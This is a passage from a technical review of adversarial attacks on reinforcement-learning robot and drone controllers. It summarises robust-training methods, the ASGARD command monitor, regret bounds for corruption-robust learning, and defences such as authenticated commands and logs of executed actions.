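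For neural networks, Tessler and colleagues train the victim and the adversary together, using DDPG. They chose α = 0.1 after trying several settings on the one-legged Hopper. In the noisy model, this lets the adversary shift a command, which ranges from −1 to 1, by at most 0.2. In most of their simulated tasks, both the noisy and probabilistic versions beat plain DDPG even when nothing disturbed the robot. The adversary's interference may simply have made the victim explore more, since the probabilistic version beat plain DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs to explore.

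Tessler and colleagues tested the finished policies with unfamiliar body weights and random actions, not with an attacker, so the results are more relevant to worn or badly modelled robots than to sabotage. The probabilistic version also did worse than plain DDPG at balancing a pole. They suggest that the settings didn't suit the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the victim to learn anything. Lee and colleagues suspected the same when their victims failed to learn from scratch against a trained attacker.

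### Training against the worst push

Nie and colleagues tested their victims against attackers that choose each push to do harm. Besides the worst-case value described earlier, their method estimates the ordinary one. In the version based on TD3, training aims for a mixture of the two:

```
choose the policy μ to maximise   ω × Q(s, μ(s))  +  (1 − ω) × Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*)
```

Q is the ordinary value, Q_adv is the value under attack, δ* is the most harmful push at this step, and ω is between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two terms pull the network's weights in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Without this correction, the normal score on Hopper fell from 3,618 to 3,073.

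The table shows average scores without an attack and under the strongest of the four attacks, which uses an estimate of Q_adv trained separately for each victim.

| Robot and algorithm | Ordinary victim, no attack | Ordinary victim, attacked | Robust victim, no attack | Robust victim, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | −114 | 3,135 | 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 | 1,319 | 4,705 | 1,936 |
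| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 1,473 | 3,413 | 2,575 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 719 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 740 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 621 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 2,941 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

The robust victims scored higher even without an attack, whereas Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced their victims' normal performance by 18 per cent. But the attack still reduced the robust victims' scores by between a quarter (Hopper with PPO) and five sixths (Ant with PPO). On HalfCheetah, the robust victim lost a slightly larger share of its score than the ordinary one, so it kept a small lead under attack only because it scored higher without one.

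Testing with only random pushes would have missed most of this damage. They lowered the ordinary TD3 victim's score on Ant only from 5,548 to 5,447, while the strongest attack lowered it to 719. All the attackers tried to reduce the score, so the experiments don't measure how easily an attacker could steer these robots to a chosen goal.

Nie and colleagues also retrained victims with the two older models, and the results contradict the claim that such training helps in normal operation. On Ant, the better of the two scored 705 without an attack, compared with 5,548 for plain TD3. On Hopper it scored 2,865, much closer to TD3's 3,155. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap on other tasks.

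Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that training against only one kind of attack, on observations or on actions, leaves a victim highly vulnerable to the two combined. Letting the training adversary use both didn't solve the problem, because it often divided its effort poorly between them. Their method, ASA-PPO, has the adversary learn how to split a shared budget. They report that victims trained this way did substantially better than the alternatives against each kind of attack and against both together.

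### Policies trained on recordings

These victims all learned by trying actions and seeing what happened. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) compares such victims with ones that learned only from recordings. The attacker strengthens or weakens each motor by its own fixed percentage for a whole episode, up to 30 per cent, or 50 per cent for Ant. An evolutionary search finds the most harmful combination of percentages. Each entry below is an average over three learning algorithms, first without the attack and then with it.

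| Robot | Trained online | Trained on an expert's recordings | Trained on a half-trained policy's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,039 → 426 | 2,533 → 376 | 1,733 → 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,187 → 4,180 | 10,814 → 595 | 5,536 → 3,281 |
| Ant | 5,641 → 1,427 | 4,467 → −1,280 | 3,980 → 1,711 |

The offline victims trained on expert recordings collapsed on HalfCheetah and Ant, while the online victims kept part of their score. On Hopper, both groups did about equally badly. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the offline setting, in which the victim never sees the result of a distorted action.

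The last column makes that explanation doubtful, because victims trained offline on mediocre recordings did better under attack than the online victims on two of the three robots. Mediocre recordings cover a wider range of situations, which Ayabe and colleagues also consider important. A fast expert gait may be easier to disrupt. Either way, narrow expert data seems a bigger problem than offline training itself. An owner could add imperfect runs to the recordings, but on HalfCheetah, using only such runs halved the normal score.

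Adding the attack to the training data, by contrast, made performance worse. When Ayabe and colleagues put harmful errors into the recorded actions, the average score on HalfCheetah under normal conditions fell from 10,814 to 857. They had left the rewards and next states unchanged, so the data paired the altered actions with the results of the original ones.

### A guard in front of the motors

A robust policy chooses safer commands but doesn't prevent them from being changed afterwards. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) is designed to repair altered commands while a drone is flying. The attacker exploits a flaw in the drone's memory to overwrite a command after the control program writes it and before the motors' software reads it. The trained networks never change, so they can be stored in read-only memory, but new commands arrive at every step and need writable memory.

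ASGARD places a small network, the monitor, just before the motors. At each step, it receives:

- the command, which the attacker may have altered;
- a summary of the drone's recent behaviour, which another network computes from the last 80 steps;
- a prediction of the state the drone should reach next.

The monitor then outputs the command that the motors will carry out, without first determining whether an attack is under way. It is trained to return correct commands unchanged and to restore altered ones. During training, a "teacher" version of the system learns with full information about each attack, such as which command it alters and by how much. A "student" version, the only one used in flight, then learns to imitate the teacher without that information.

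The monitor protects only against tampering that happens before commands reach it. Its output is a new command in writable memory, which, by the paper's reasoning, an attacker could also overwrite. Salehi and Pattabiraman claim only that the monitor "shortens the attacker's effective tampering window". It would not affect an attacker on the wire to the motors or inside them.

They tested the system on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to reach a series of points. The attacks added errors to pitch (forward movement), roll (sideways movement), thrust (vertical movement) or gain (overall speed). The main comparison was ARMOR, a controller designed to withstand false sensor readings. The table shows the percentage of missions completed and, after the slash, the percentage that ended in a crash.

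| Altered command | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18 / 69 | 25 / 57 | 95 / 0 |
| Roll | 19 / 80 | 23 / 75 | 94 / 0 |
| Thrust | 61 / 3 | 68 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gain | 64 / 35 | 85 / 14 | 94 / 0 |
| All four | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 10 |

ASGARD also completed every mission when the error in roll grew slowly, while ARMOR crashed every time. ASGARD was weaker against broad or unfamiliar attacks. It failed a third of its missions when all four commands were altered. After training against attacks on gain alone, it completed 44 per cent of missions with altered pitch. Its average success rate against unfamiliar attacks was 1.6 or 2.4 times ARMOR's, depending on the training attack, which is somewhat less than the "2–3×" stated in the paper.

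The attacks added errors from preset ranges, and no attacker was trained to evade the monitor in the way that Lee and colleagues trained attackers against their victims. The experiments also omit an obvious, simpler defence. If the attacker can alter only the commands, software could run the policy again just before the commands reach the motors and use that result. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the trained monitor adds.

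ASGARD's effect on normal flight is also uncertain. It earned the same maximum reward as the ordinary controller when there were no attacks in either training or testing, but a monitor trained with attacks might sometimes change a correct command.

### Learning from partly false experience

Theorists study how the regret of an agent that is still learning, measured by the true rewards, grows with C, the total amount of tampering. A cart that has settled in the middle of its track has almost no regret in the altered environment, but it loses 0.9 per episode in the true one.

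*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave the first guarantee of this kind for tasks with states. Its regret bound over T episodes is of order C√T + C², where C is the amount of tampering. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the product of C and √T from the bound.

BARBAR-RL treats each complete policy as an arm in a bandit problem. It runs in increasingly long phases and picks policies at random, favouring the promising ones. It never permanently discards a policy, so a policy that looked bad because of early tampering can recover. The regret is of order √T + C², or √T + C if the attacker alters only rewards.

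This guarantee holds only if the attacker decides on its changes before seeing which policy the learner has picked. If the learner tries a policy in 1 per cent of episodes, an attacker who can't see the choice has to tamper with every episode to be sure of spoiling that policy's results, while one who can see it needs to tamper with only that 1 per cent. Picking at random then no longer protects the learner. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes a worse effect in algorithms that multiply the reward of a rare action to make up for its rarity. If the learner picks an action 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies the reward by 100, including any change the attacker has made to it.

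Chen and colleagues use a second algorithm, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, against attackers who swap the action after the learner has chosen it. It permanently discards a policy only when that policy trails by a margin wide enough that the best policy survives as long as C stays below roughly √T. Its regret is also of order √T + C². Rangi and colleagues attribute this bound to BARBAR-RL, but their argument that a general attack needs tampering of order √T still holds if BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL is used instead.

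Ignoring constants, C = 500 adds C² = 250,000 to the regret bound, or 0.25 per episode over a million episodes. At C = 1,000, C² equals the number of episodes, so the bound no longer rules out a loss in every episode.

The bound has large constants. For Liu and Lai's ring, with ten positions, five moves and ten steps, it multiplies √T by about 350,000, so it falls below the largest possible loss only after more than a billion episodes. It also multiplies the square of the changes to transitions by 500, but divides the square of the changes to rewards by 50,000. Swapping an action changes where the learner goes, so it counts as a change to transitions and is multiplied by the larger factor. The algorithm is also infeasible on the ring, because its computing time grows with the number of policies, and the ring has about 10^70. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both of their algorithms are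 inefficient.

### What the later bounds require

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the C² term in the regret bound to C without needing to know C, the amount of tampering. They run several learners in parallel, each designed for a different amount of tampering, and switch between them based on how well each performs. But they also assume that the attacker decides using only past episodes.

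That condition makes the bound useless against an attack that changes few actions, because C grows even in episodes where the attacker changes none. Suppose the attacker sends "left" whenever the cart chooses "right" at position 2. If the attacker must decide this in advance, the environment counts as altered in every episode, even if the cart never makes that move. After 10,000 episodes, C is at least of order 10,000, although the attacker intervenes at most 333 times. Since the bound is √T + C, it allows the learner to lose reward in every episode.

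Wang and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of order √T + C^α for any α < 2 when the attacker sees the learner's choice and the learner doesn't know C. The limit also applies to problems with states, because bandits are a special case of them. A learner that knows C can avoid the C² term, as the table shows. K is the number of arms, and d is the number of features that determine the reward in a linear bandit.

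| Learner | Attacker sees the current choice | Learner knows C | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR-RL, by Chen and colleagues | No | No | √T + C² |
| BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL, by Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | √T + C² |
| Wei and colleagues, finite states | No | No | √T + C |
| Wang and colleagues, bandits | Yes | No | √(KT) + KC² |
| Wang and colleagues, bandits | Yes | Yes | √(KT) + KC |
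| Di and Gu, linear bandits | Yes | Yes | √(dT log K) + dC |

Di and Gu's bound, from October 2026, is the newest and matches the known lower limit on the loss from tampering, up to logarithmic factors. The learner has to know T in advance. The result covers altered rewards in a problem without states, so it doesn't apply directly to swapped actions on a robot.

For learners that build a model of an environment with states, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a bound that also grows in proportion to a known C. If C is unknown, the designer has to set a tolerance in advance, which involves the same trade-off as in MOUCB.

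### Why cheap attacks and guarantees can coexist

A learner with a proven guarantee can still be vulnerable to an attack that needs only a few interventions. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if a learner's regret without an attacker is R, an attack with a total budget of order R can make it lose reward at a constant rate.

A learner with low regret soon stops choosing actions that seem bad, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Over T rounds, UCB's regret grows like log T, and so does the number of actions an attacker must alter to mislead it. The LCB-H attack also needs only a logarithmic number of alterations against UCB-H, which was designed for unaltered feedback and has no guarantee against tampering.

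A learner whose regret is of order √T can withstand more, but √T is still a tiny share of a long run, such as 1,000 in a million episodes. The guarantee of order √T + C² also stops being useful when C reaches 1,000 in such a run, because C² then equals the number of episodes.

A learner that knows C can move the threshold, but preparing for that much tampering may reduce its reward even if nobody attacks, because it can't trust a result until it has repeated it many times. With ten arms, ten million rounds and an expected C of 100,000, the term KC is a million, so the learner may lose 0.1 per round before constants.

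### Signed commands and a record of what was done

An engineer could also try to directly make the executed action match the chosen one. Two measures for doing this are described below, but none of the studies discussed here tests either one against these attacks.

Authenticated commands each carry a code that the controller computes with a secret key and a running number. The motor rejects any command whose code is wrong, so an attacker on the connection cannot invent a command or replay an old one. The attacker can still block commands, and the effect depends on what the motor does when no valid command arrives.

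If the cart stays where it is by default, blocking "right" at position 2 makes "right" look exactly as good as "stay" rather than worse. The attacker can no longer substitute "left", which created the 0.3 gap that taught the cart to stay in the middle. Blocking alone could still bring down a drone whose rotors stop by default. Signing also doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the command in the controller's memory before the controller signs it, or against one inside the motor.

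A trustworthy log of executed actions wouldn't stop the attacker from changing the agent's movements, but it would stop the learner from crediting the results to the wrong action. When the attacker turns "right" into "left", the learner would record that "left" from position 2 leads to position 1 and gives a reward of 0.2, which is true. An optimistic learner such as UCB-H would then still have no results for "right", so its estimate for that action would stay high and it would keep trying it. The number of interventions the attacker needs would therefore grow in proportion to the length of the run.

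A log of the chosen and executed actions would also expose the attack. When the agent chooses from a short list of moves, a single mismatch is enough of a warning. Detection is harder with continuous commands because real motors never do exactly what the controller asks. The owner has to allow some error, and an attacker can hide small changes within it. The measurements of executed actions must also come from a sensor that the attacker doesn't control, such as one that reads a wheel's actual rotation.
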